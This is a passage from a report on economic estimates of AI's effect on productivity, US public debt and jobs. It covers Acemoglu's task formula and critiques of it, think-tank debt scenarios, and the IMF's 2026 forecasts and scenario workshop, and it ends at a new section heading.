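*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* goes well past this limit, and its calculation shows how easily the formula misleads when the savings are large. The paper puts the average gain in workers' productivity over the decade at 175 percent. It multiplies this by the 19.9 percent of tasks exposed and a labour share of 57 percent, which gives a gain of about 20 percent, thirty times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. But a worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 36 percent of the original time, so the saving is 64 percent. Using that saving in the formula gives a gain of 7.2 percent. The calculation also omits the share of exposed tasks worth automating, which Acemoglu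 puts at 23 percent. Including it lowers the gain to 1.7 percent. Most of the difference between the two papers' estimates therefore comes from how the numbers enter the formula, and only part from better AI.

Newer data on time savings differ a lot from the early experiments. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those that Anthropic used in January 2026. Both estimates cover tasks that make up just under a fifth of the national wage bill. A one-hour task takes about 45 minutes with AI in the experiments behind Acemoglu's figure, compared with about six minutes in Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. Anthropic's estimate starts at 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year and falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after adjustments. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at, so the records must overstate the saving on an average exposed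 task. Even after a large discount, the saving would be well above the 27 percent in Acemoglu's estimate. Of all his inputs, the time saving rests on the most outdated evidence.

### Scoring exposure again

Several groups have tried to update exposure estimates by rating the same tasks with newer models in mind. Their results are better evidence about the ratings than about AI.

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between raters, with agreement as low as 57 percent. Yin reports in IZA World of Labor that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranges from 14 to 51 percent, depending on which of four models does the rating. In Acemoglu's formula, a spread that large would matter about as much as the gap between his estimate and the lower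 end of the OECD's.

Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for the AI agents of 2026 and had seven freely downloadable models apply it to 18,796 tasks. The average score is 0.47 when the models use only the task description. It falls to 0.31 when they are also given news, research and details of the workplace and have to identify what takes up most of the time. Adjusting the scores to match recorded use of Claude lowers the average to 0.26. After three years of rapid improvement in AI, measured exposure therefore ranges from a quarter below the 2023 benchmark of 0.35 to a third above it, depending on the method.

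Given the extra evidence, most of the seven models rate more tasks as directly exposed than the 13.5 percent GPT-4 chose in 2023. But they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the class that needs further software or image understanding, compared with 41 percent in the benchmark. Raters in 2023 gave much more credit than the newer ones do to software that someone might build. If only direct exposure counts, 8.6 million US workers are in highly exposed occupations under the adjusted index and 5.5 million under the benchmark. With the usual half weight for the other class, the adjusted index gives the lower figure, 30.1 million compared with 36.2 million.

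The halving threshold also hides progress. A task that AI could help a worker do in half the time in 2023 and can do by itself in 2026 gets the same top score in both years. That improvement should be counted in the estimated savings, so an economist who updates exposure but keeps the savings from the 2023 experiments will miss it.

Other new ratings look steadier. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Three recent models give average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. These scores correlate at above 0.9 with the 2023 ratings, but at only about 0.4 when tasks that need a physical presence are excluded. Both sets of ratings score physical work low, but they match much less closely on which office tasks are most open to AI, and productivity estimates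 depend mainly on those tasks.

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes exposure scores as measurements "whose validity decays rapidly" and recommends that researchers revalidate them regularly. This would help only if each round used the same raters and rules as the last, or at least reported results under both the old and new ones. Otherwise, a change in the exposed share could come from either better AI or a stricter rater.

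### What the formula cannot hold

The multiplication leaves out some effects of better AI, however often researchers update the inputs, because the list includes only tasks that people do now. If AI lets a small firm offer every customer a legal opinion that only large companies could afford before, the cost of existing legal work may not change, and the formula would then show no gain. Acemoglu thinks new tasks matter more than doing old ones faster, but he leaves them out because, as he told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet".

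AI's effect on research is harder to add to these estimates. Cheaper accounting raises the level of output once, but faster research can raise growth for as long as it continues, because discoveries build on one another. The formula counts only the savings on scientists' wages, just as it does for accountants. Arnon says his projection leaves out new products, changes in quality and AI's effect on innovation, which he notes could be positive or negative.

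Adding up tasks also works badly for AI that can do whole jobs. Suppose a claims clerk does ten tasks of equal length and AI learns nine of them. The insurer still needs a clerk for the tenth, so every file has to wait for one. When AI learns the last task, the insurer can settle claims at night and stop organising the work around office hours. Yet the formula gives the tenth task the same value as each of the others. Eloundou and colleagues warned that if jobs do not really divide into separate tasks, their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated".

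*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead sets out explicit trajectories to 2030. Its results range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to growth of 15 percent a year.

### Acemoglu's defence and the replies

Acemoglu mainly defends his inputs as, if anything, generous. The experiments tested work that is easy for AI to learn, with right answers that someone can check. Much of the economy's work depends on context and has no clear measure of success, so he expects smaller savings there. For example, he wrote in Fortune (2024) that doctors could use AI for diagnosis but would need far more reliable models than those available. He estimates that AI could meaningfully affect only 4.6 percent of tasks within the decade (the 19.9 percent times the 23 percent).

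Daron Acemoglu still expects AI to automate about 5 percent of tasks profitably and to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He argued that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubts is near. In October remarks collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he granted that current models have impressive capabilities but suggested that their developers may be building a distorted form of intelligence.

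Some critics accept the formula but dispute its inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel released the same year. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with inputs based on different readings of the research, and their central estimate is about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Arnon's objection about the middle band concerns only one input, but it is the most concrete criticism because anyone can check it against the published definitions.

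The economic evidence so far does not show whether Acemoglu's or Arnon's estimate is more accurate. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff, find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Both estimates are consistent with a small effect at this stage, since Arnon projects that AI will add almost nothing in 2025 but more than twice Acemoglu's total by 2035.

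His argument about general intelligence is stronger against forecasts of explosive growth than against a gain of 2 or 3 percent. His estimate would quadruple if exposure and the share of tasks worth automating both doubled, and that would require only AI that handles somewhat more office work, more cheaply, than the models of 2023. His caution about difficult tasks may well be right for the models he studied. But by giving nearly the same figures in 2026 as in 2024, he is also forecasting that improvements in AI over those two years and the next eight will hardly change which tasks are worth automating or how much automating them saves. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 cannot support that forecast, because they tested only the models available then.

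## Think-tank scenarios for growth and public debt

Several think-tank studies of US public debt assume how much AI adds to growth, or how many jobs it destroys, instead of estimating this from a list of tasks. They then calculate the effect on the federal budget. Most start from the Congressional Budget Office's long-term baseline, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), reports that the government would spend 27.9 percent of GDP in 2056 and collect 18.8 percent.

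### How growth changes the debt ratio

The change in debt from one year to the next follows a simple rule:

next year's debt = (debt × (1 + interest rate) + deficit before interest) ÷ (1 + growth of output)

Debt and the deficit are percentages of output, and growth includes inflation. A country with output of 100 and debt of 100, which is close to the American position, might borrow 3.5 to pay interest at 3.5 percent and another 2.5 to cover the rest of its deficit. Its debt would then rise to 106. If output grew by 4 percent to 104, the new ratio of debt to output would be 106 ÷ 104, or 101.9 percent.

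If AI raises growth to 4.5 percent, debt is still 106 but output is 104.5, so the ratio is 101.4 percent. Faster growth usually raises interest rates, because firms want to borrow more to invest. If the interest rate also rises by half a point, debt reaches 106.5 and the ratio returns to 101.9 percent. The table repeats the calculation for 30 years and adds a case in which government spending grows more slowly than output.

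| Case | Growth | Interest rate | Deficit before interest | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost from AI | 4.0 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 154 percent |
| Faster growth | 4.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 138 percent |
| Higher interest rate as well | 4.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 2.5 percent | 154 percent |
| Spending also lags behind output | 4.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.5 percent | 127 percent |

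Real governments pay the higher rate only as they refinance old debt, so they keep some of the gain in the third case. But most of any large improvement has to come from a smaller deficit before interest.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this calculation in much more detail. *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, which CBO published in May 2025, tests eight departures from a baseline in which debt reaches 156 percent of output in 2055. If productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year, debt reaches only 113 percent, according to *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times. In an earlier edition of its report, CBO projected that debt in 2053 would be 137 percent of output with the same faster growth and 228 percent with growth half a point slower. The baseline for that year was 181 percent, according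 to CRFB's *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections*, so faster growth lowered debt by about the same amount in both editions.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) applies the 2025 test to the newer baseline. Raising productivity growth by half a percentage point lowers debt in 2056 from 175 to 136 percent of output. Of that 39-point reduction, 30 points come from slower growth in spending relative to output, only 2 from higher revenue, and 7 from the combined effect of higher output and higher interest rates on existing debt. If interest rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

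Spending lags partly because of how Congress wrote the law. Social Security, the public pension, ties a new retiree's benefit to wages but raises it only with prices after that, so faster wage growth does not increase benefits already being paid. The budget office adds to the lag by assuming in its test that faster growth does not raise the spending that Congress sets each year, such as defence and education. Dynan and colleagues find this implausible and let such spending grow with the economy after the first decade and a transition period, but it still falls from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of output.

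They warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because Congress has for decades kept revenue, and most spending outside Social Security and the main health programmes, roughly stable relative to output. If Congress did so again, that spending would keep pace with output, and part of the 30 points would disappear. In a model run described in the Washington Examiner, faster productivity growth increases the deficit, because higher interest costs and more expensive health care outweigh the extra tax revenue. That is possible under the rule above, and the result depends mainly on how strongly interest rates and health spending respond.

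### Who earns the extra income

Dynan and colleagues build four scenarios around these calculations. The table shows productivity growth for private business outside farming, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy. This growth is in addition to the 0.1 point that the budget office already attributes to AI.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
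|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | not applicable | 175 percent |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income | 136 percent |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | none | the top fifth | 126 percent |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2 percent | the top fifth | 126 percent |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 percent |

Inequality helps the budget here because the government collects more when the gains go to the top fifth of households, who pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The "job losses" case has the same debt because, by assumption, the remaining workers make up the lost output, and because it excludes the extra benefits that unemployed people would claim.

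In the "capital wins" case, output is 35 percent higher after 30 years, compared with 16 percent in the others, yet debt is no lower than with unequal gains because the government taxes capital more lightly than wages. The paper assumes that half the new income comes from fresh investment with ordinary returns, taxed at about 10 percent, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28 percent. The average is 19 percent, which the paper lowers to 15 to allow for evasion. If the income went to both capital and labour within the top fifth, the 25.9 percent rate would apply, and debt would fall by 94 points, to 81 percent of output. Growth is the same in both versions, so the 45-point difference comes entirely from who earns the income. Who earns it depends partly on whether AI can take over people's work or only help them with it.

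### Displaced workers and other costs

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, included the cost of supporting displaced workers in its May 2026 estimates. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports these estimates, in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade.

| Yale's cases | Debt in 2035 |
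|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 percent |
| AI surge with full employment | 100.3 percent |
| Fewer people in the labour force, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108 percent |
| Fewer people in the labour force, $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112 percent |

The smaller payment roughly equals current unemployment insurance benefits, and the larger one equals the average retirement benefit. The larger payment eliminates about two-thirds of the budget gain. Both displacement cases have the same technology and productivity growth, so the 4-point difference between them comes from the size of the payment Congress chooses.

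In July the Budget Lab looked at revenue alone. With growth of 3.3 percent a year and a falling share of income going to labour, the government would collect $216 billion more in 2030, when the projected deficit is $2.2 trillion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). According to Reason (2026), one extra percentage point of productivity growth would bring in $834 billion in 2036, only a fifth of the deficit it projects under current policies.

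In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) simulate four cases over ten years. One is an ordinary, broad rise in productivity, one disrupts the labour market, one mainly improves health, and the last combines all three. A once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of output to 2 percent, but five side effects of AI could offset more than half of this improvement.

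Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives sizes for most of them:

- Longer lives add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, who claim pensions and health care.
- About 6 million fewer people work, which lowers tax receipts and raises spending on income support.
- Income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Higher interest rates add around $60 billion to the cost of the debt.
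- An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

The full gain before these costs is $2.2 trillion by 2036, so the five together must cost more than $1.1 trillion. Even if the entire defence sum fell in 2036, defence and interest would come to about $410 billion. Most of the loss must therefore come from longer lives, lost jobs and the shift to capital, which depend heavily on what AI turns out to be good at. An AI that improves medicine but replaces few workers would affect the budget quite differently from one that does office work well and medicine badly.

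### What AI would have to do

*CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) explains that the Congressional Budget Office bases its long-run productivity forecast on a weighted average of the past 25 years. The office's test adds half a percentage point to that forecast, an increase that could come from better infrastructure or good luck as well as from AI. The column in The Irish Times acknowledges that the office did not attribute the increase to AI alone, but then calls the result "the CBO's upbeat AI scenario". It also quotes the investment firm Apollo as suggesting that "AI could solve the US fiscal problem".

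Dynan and colleagues attribute the extra growth in their scenarios to AI, but they say very little about the technology and give no dates for the two developments they mention. In the "job losses" case, AI displaces "first, perhaps, call-center workers, and then some types of lawyers". They also expect machines to provide more personal care in future without replacing human care, which matters because they suggest care work as a source of public jobs.

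The task formula from the previous section shows roughly how useful AI must be to produce the scenarios' growth figures. The mildest scenario, "shared gains", adds half a point a year to productivity growth in three-quarters of the economy, which raises overall productivity by almost 4 percent in ten years. Acemoglu's estimate exceeds that if exposure, the share worth automating and the saving all double, but not if only the first two do. So even the first decade of this scenario needs AI much more useful than the models of 2023. Over 30 years the gain is about 12 percent, which is above the formula's ceiling of 10.6 percent for Acemoglu's exposed tasks. To reach it by 2056, AI would have to do many kinds of work that he did not count, speed up research or create new products.

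The AI capabilities assumed in "Capital wins" are harder to infer. AI adds about a third to output over 30 years but leaves wages no higher than they would have been without it, which suggests AI that can compete with people for many kinds of work. Yet it displaces only 6 percent of workers. AI may be able to do most jobs while firms are slow to use it, or it may replace a few occupations completely and weaken everyone else's bargaining position. The scenario does not specify which, and the two explanations would lead to different expectations for the years after 2056.

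Even in Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive case, output grows only roughly 2.7 percent a year in the first decade. That is about 0.9 percentage points above the baseline, but less than the White House expects in its ordinary budget forecast. They list several possibilities that they leave out, including small effects from AI, larger gains for lower-paid workers and a general move to shorter hours, but they don't list growth well above their top case.

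The Brookings cases are based on past productivity booms, and their summary defines them by their economic effects. The health case comes closest to implying a particular ability, since AI must diagnose or treat people well enough to lower death rates. Bove mentions one existing system that identifies patients at risk of sepsis and is associated with a 17 percent relative fall in deaths. Estimating how much further medical AI would have to improve to add 3 million pensioners requires medical expertise as much as economic expertise.

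Yale's inputs are based indirectly on a description of AI. The Budget Lab took its productivity figure from a survey of economists and technologists, apparently the one by Karger and colleagues, which describes three levels of AI for 2030. At the "slow" level, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. At the "moderate" level, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. At the "rapid" level, it outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer-service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. The survey counts an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

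Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 under the "rapid" level as 3.3 percent, the same as in Yale's July estimate. If Yale's figure comes from that forecast, the $216 billion is the revenue in a world where AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A reader of the Axios report would not guess this, because it uses "rapid" to describe economic growth.

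### Scenarios that name capability

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, took the opposite approach in a report for the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios* (Samson, Kalash and Zivkovic, 2025) describes four futures and gives each a paragraph on technological capabilities. In "flat AI" there are no major breakthroughs and only patchy progress on existing systems. Advances are incremental in both "US-led AI", where large American companies lead them, and "multipolar AI", where they are spread across many countries. The fourth future is artificial general intelligence, which the report defines as AI that learns and acts at or above human level in almost all cognitive tasks. The report leaves out anything more capable.

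The four scenarios cover only three levels of capability, because the middle two differ mainly in who controls the technology. They are also qualitative, so a finance ministry cannot put them into a debt model. Each scenario combines assumptions about technology and politics. "Flat AI", for example, also includes export controls and little international cooperation. None of the four fits well if AI improves quickly while countries close their markets.

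Even so, anyone can check the scenarios against events. "Flat AI" already looks doubtful because the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising quickly. Capability test results could not cast doubt on "shared gains" or "capital wins" in the same way.

Dynan and colleagues still had good reasons to leave out AI capability. A budget economist has no special knowledge of how AI will develop, and debt responds to growth, wages and employment whatever their cause. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect it at different times. So an economist who described the technology in detail would still have to guess most of what matters for debt.

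But the same economists' forecasts depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. According to Morningstar, their median growth forecast for 2050 is 2 percent with slow progress in AI, 2.8 percent with moderate progress and 3.5 percent with rapid progress. That spread is wider than the one between the baseline and "capital wins". Defining scenarios by capability also makes it easier to assign them probabilities, which Dynan and colleagues considered "exceedingly difficult" for their own scenarios. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress by 2030 and 14 percent to rapid progress, and a budget model could use those figures directly.

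More seriously, governments could not tell which of the purely economic scenarios was under way. In the "job losses" case, unemployment rises by one point and labour-force participation falls by one point over the first decade. In "capital wins", unemployment rises by two points and participation falls by four, but over three decades. If those changes are steady, total job loss after ten years is the same in both cases. Output growth differs by about 0.4 points a year, well within the usual error of a ten-year forecast. The share of income going to capital would be a clearer sign, but it also changes for other reasons, and it would take years to tell the cases apart.

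Evidence about AI itself could arrive sooner. The two cases differ most in whether displaced workers can find new jobs, so a key question is whether AI can also do the work that, for example, a laid-off call-centre agent would retrain for. Researchers could test this on the day a new model is released.

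## The International Monetary Fund's forecasts and scenario exercise

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty and regularly reviews its members' economies, approached AI in two different ways in 2026. Its *World Economic Outlook*, a set of forecasts published in April and October and updated in January and July, treats AI as a source of investment, trade and possible productivity gains. It forecasts growth without stating how it assumes AI's capabilities will develop. In April, IMF staff also published a paper about a workshop where economists and AI specialists assumed that AI would be able to do most human work by the early 2030s and discussed what would follow. The paper gives no numerical estimates for growth, jobs or debt.

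### AI in the central forecast

| Edition (2026) | World growth in 2026 | World growth in 2027 | AI in the central forecast | AI among the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 percent | 3.2 percent | More investment | Faster productivity growth, or a fall in AI share prices |
| April | 3.1 percent | 3.2 percent | Technology spending and exports | Lower expectations of AI's effect on productivity |
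| July | 3.0 percent | 3.4 percent | Demand for AI hardware | A fall in financial markets |
| October | 3.1 percent | 3.4 percent | Investment in AI infrastructure | Three scenarios, including a bust |

The IMF raised its forecast for 2026 in January, partly because of stronger investment in technology and AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. War in the Middle East then drove up energy prices, and by July AI investment had become a key force cushioning the world economy, as Asoodani (2026) reported in *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) says AI-driven demand is lifting the countries that supply the technology industry. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes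 October's slight improvement largely to the same investment, which led to upgrades for hardware exporters such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand.

This boost comes from construction and chip sales and does not depend on AI later raising productivity. The country paying for a data centre may gain little from it at first. In its April edition, the IMF (2026) observed that US technology spending stayed strong in late 2025, but that much of it went on imports, which offset the effect on US output. To include the boom in a forecast, economists must estimate how long companies will keep spending, but they don't need to predict what AI will be able to do. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF assumed in its October forecast that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

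The April forecast depends on AI's capabilities indirectly, through productivity. The IMF expects strong US productivity growth to "gradually fade and converge to historical norms". That could happen even if AI keeps improving quickly, because firms may be slow to adopt it or something else may hold productivity back, but the forecast does not separate these possibilities. The IMF says in the same chapter that AI may yet put the world on a higher growth path, but its central figures do not include this.

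### The range of possible gains

January's upside case adds up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the range depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how ready countries are for it in areas such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short* quotes the IMF as expecting lasting growth if "faster AI adoption" led to strong productivity gains. Neither account mentions better models as a reason for the range.

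The IMF's January range would add 1 to 8 percent to output after ten years, and the task formula offers a rough guide to what reaching each end would require. Acemoglu's estimate, including the resulting investment, is about 1 percent of output, which matches the bottom of the range. If firms used AI for every task he counts as exposed, instead of 23 percent of them, productivity would rise by 2.9 percent and output by about 4.3 percent. This would add roughly 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, about half the top of the range.

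So adoption alone would produce only about half of the 0.8 points, at least with Acemoglu's inputs. Reaching 0.8 requires assuming either that AI improves or that, as Arnon estimates, the AI of 2023 could already do more than Acemoglu counts. Acemoglu's figures are also for the United States, and AI can help with a smaller share of work worldwide. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), cites the Fund's estimate that AI could affect about 40 percent of jobs globally and 60 percent in advanced economies.

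Georgieva puts the likely boost "on the order of half a percentage point annually over the next decade", slightly above the middle of January's range. She adds that technological transformations rarely happen overnight, because businesses, workers and consumers have to adapt. This is also a reasonable argument about adoption, but it is unclear whether her estimate assumes wide use of today's AI or limited use of much better AI.

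### The investment bust

In its downside case, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) warns that AI companies might not earn enough to justify their share prices. It cites an October 2025 scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, lowers world growth by 0.4 percent relative to the baseline. Even a modest fall could noticeably reduce consumer spending, because US shares are now worth 226 percent of annual output, compared with 132 percent in 2001.

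A year later the possible damage looked larger. According to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the October 2026 outlook considers three ways the boom could go:

- Widespread use of AI raises productivity, and growth is strong with inflation under control.
- AI delivers on its promise, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth suffers for a while, though the productivity gains arrive eventually.
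- AI disappoints, or AI companies earn much less than investors expect. US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices crash and the dollar weakens.

The bust lowers world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. April's severe war scenario lowered growth in 2026 by the same amount, to close to 2 percent, which the IMF treats as the threshold of a global recession. The IMF does not say which of the three outcomes is most likely, and it stresses that the bust is not a forecast.

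"Delivers on its promise" is the closest these descriptions come to an assumption about capability, and the promise is undefined. The bust also combines two different events. In one, AI stops improving or proves less useful than expected, and the data centres are a bad investment for everyone. In the other, AI works very well but competition drives its price down, so developers and their lenders lose money while their customers get cheap, capable AI. Share prices might fall just as far in both cases, but growth in the 2030s would be much higher in the second. A finance minister deciding whether a fall in revenue was temporary would want to know which had happened.

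### A workshop with fast progress assumed

The workshop took place on 10 and 11 December 2025, about a month before the January forecast. The IMF organised it with a University of Virginia research group led by the economist Anton Korinek. He had introduced the approach to the Fund's readers in December 2023, when he set out three scenarios in its magazine, *Finance & Development*. In the first, AI developed much like earlier technologies. In the second, it learned to do all human work within 20 years, and in the third, it did so within five years.

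The workshop's exercise assumed a capability path close to the fastest of these and varied adoption instead. The IMF's *Scenario Planning Workshop on the Global Economic and Financial Implications* (2025) told participants to expect AI that could do "many cognitive and manual tasks", in the spirit of preparing for "out-of-distribution events", those unlike anything in past data. In the main text of the resulting paper, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), AI can do "a wide range" of such tasks by the early 2030s. An appendix goes further, with AI that reaches the level of human experts within five years, can do most cognitive and physical tasks, and replaces workers across the economy with the help of robots.

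Barhoumi and colleagues took these timelines from the heads of leading AI companies and acknowledge that they are much faster than the median economic forecast. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, which would involve a similar level of capability. The workshop's deadline is a little later, so the same economists would presumably give its scenario somewhat better odds, but it is still far from their central expectation.

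About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups, each with one of two adoption scenarios and a few policy areas to consider. They first discussed what would happen if governments did nothing and then how governments might respond. In the slower scenario, called "baseline diffusion", regulation, job protection, public hostility and a lack of infrastructure hold back AI adoption. In "runaway diffusion", AI agents help spread the technology, robots build more robots, and some firms have few or no employees.

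### What the participants expected

| | Slower adoption | Runaway adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Higher, but very uneven between industries | Higher still |
| Jobs | Younger workers lose most, while licences, unions and politics protect older ones | Broad losses in services and manufacturing |
| Migration | Displaced workers look for countries that have not yet automated their tasks | Richer countries need fewer migrants and restrict entry |
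| Public finances | Gradual but persistent pressure | Pressure that may outpace governments' ability to adapt |

Tax revenue falls in both scenarios because governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Participants thought that higher taxes on companies would replace only part of the loss, since capital can move to another country. Countries that mainly buy AI services fare worst because much of the profit goes to firms based elsewhere. More people also need support, but unemployment insurance tied to past jobs reaches fewer of them. The participants favoured taxing unusually high profits and the capital income of individuals, and advised against a simple "robot tax". In the runaway adoption scenario, they thought governments might come under pressure to pay everyone a basic income. These conclusions point in the same direction as the "capital wins" case by Dynan and colleagues, though the workshop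 did not estimate the size of any effect.

Inflation becomes harder to read. Automation lets the economy produce more, which lowers prices, but companies also borrow and spend more on machines, which raises them, while people who lose their jobs spend less. The participants could not say which effect would win. A central bank normally treats high unemployment as a sign that the economy has room to grow without inflation. If machines do much of the work, unemployment can be high while power stations and data centres are already running at full capacity, and cutting interest rates would then mostly push up prices. (The central banks have their own analyses of this problem.)

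Banks could suffer losses well before the economy sees most of the benefit from AI. The transition hurts people who already have jobs and mortgages, while the gains go largely to new firms and heavy users of AI. When those people cannot repay their loans, banks lose money and lend less to everyone. Data-centre equipment may also become outdated before the companies that borrowed to build the centres have paid for it.

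The slower scenario includes an investment bust in 2027. Returns from AI disappoint investors, who begin to doubt the developers' projections, and firms that borrowed for data centres come under financial strain. AI still matches human experts a few years later. A collapse in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had stalled, a point that the October forecast's third scenario obscures.

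### What the exercise left out

Holding capability fixed was useful because most participants knew more about taxes, banks or labour markets than about machine learning, and they could easily have spent the half-day session arguing about when advanced AI would arrive. It also meant that any difference between the two scenarios had to come from adoption and from how institutions coped. Finally, the exercise made officials think through a case that their usual forecasts exclude.

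The scenario exercise could not show how much capability matters, because its two scenarios assumed identical technology and differed only in other ways. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that the speed of adoption, and what AI needs around it, such as skills and energy, will shape the outcome, "not frontier capability alone". This may well be true, and papers on bottlenecks presented on the first day support it, but the scenarios add little evidence for it. A third group with slow progress and fast adoption would have tested the claim. If its members had expected almost the same job losses as the runaway group, that would have suggested that adoption matters more than capability.

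Leaving out slow progress also makes the policy advice harder to use. Some of the recommendations, such as better data on where firms use AI, would be cheap and useful even if models stopped improving. Separating social insurance from employment is a much larger change, and a government would want to know whether it would make sense if AI remained a helpful office tool. Speakers on the first day discussed stalled progress, and the paper says that even slower improvement would be highly disruptive, but none of the groups worked through such a case.

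Capability and adoption are not fully independent either, because firms adopt reliable AI more readily. Very capable agents could also do much of the work of installing AI, as they do in the runaway scenario. Slow adoption is therefore easier to imagine with mediocre AI than with AI that matches experts at most tasks. With expert-level AI, it would require strong resistance from regulators and the public, which the organisers did build into the scenario.

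### From the workshop to the forecasts

Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that "there is no single 'baseline' AI future" for policymakers to assume, so advice has to work across many possible futures. In the same month, the IMF published a central forecast, as its members expect it to. The conclusion and the forecast are easy to reconcile for growth in 2026 and 2027, because even runaway adoption would have had little time to change the world economy. They conflict more by the end of the forecast period. The April outlook projects that US public debt will rise from 124 percent of output in 2025 to 142 percent in 2031. By about that year in the workshop's scenarios, AI can do most jobs and taxes on wages are bringing in less revenue.

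The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also has more official standing than the workshop paper. The paper gives its authors' views and not necessarily those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board, which represents member governments. The *Outlook* carries a similar disclaimer because it presents the views of staff, but the executive directors discussed the October edition before publication. Governments and investors also treat the *Outlook*'s forecast as the Fund's own.

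Little in the later forecasts can be traced to the workshop. The October outlook has more AI scenarios than January's update, and its bust arrives at about the same time as the one in the slower scenario. But the IMF had already modelled a fall in AI shares in October 2025, two months before the workshop, so the idea did not originate at the workshop. None of the three October outcomes, as reported, starts from a stated level of capability. Kurtenbach reports that the forecast describes growth as shifting between countries according to their exposure to the war and to AI demand. That resembles the paper's advice to treat AI as a shock that affects countries differently, but the forecast concerns hardware sales, while the workshop dealt with machines that replace workers.

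The paper mostly lists work still to do on the Fund's advice to individual countries. It suggests that budget analysis could include a lasting fall in labour's share of income and calls for regular updates to the scenarios as AI advances. A review of a member's economy that assumed a shrinking wage bill when projecting the country's debt would be clear evidence that the exercise had changed the Fund's practice.

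In the October material, the IMF takes account of what AI can do when it assesses security threats, but its growth figures still rest on how widely people use AI. Georgieva writes that AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws until attack and defence happen at machine speed, and that a major attack on payments or bank deposits could undermine confidence. 凤凰网 reports that the IMF also considers what would happen to markets if a complex AI program went out of control.

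## Central banks on growth, interest rates and financial stability

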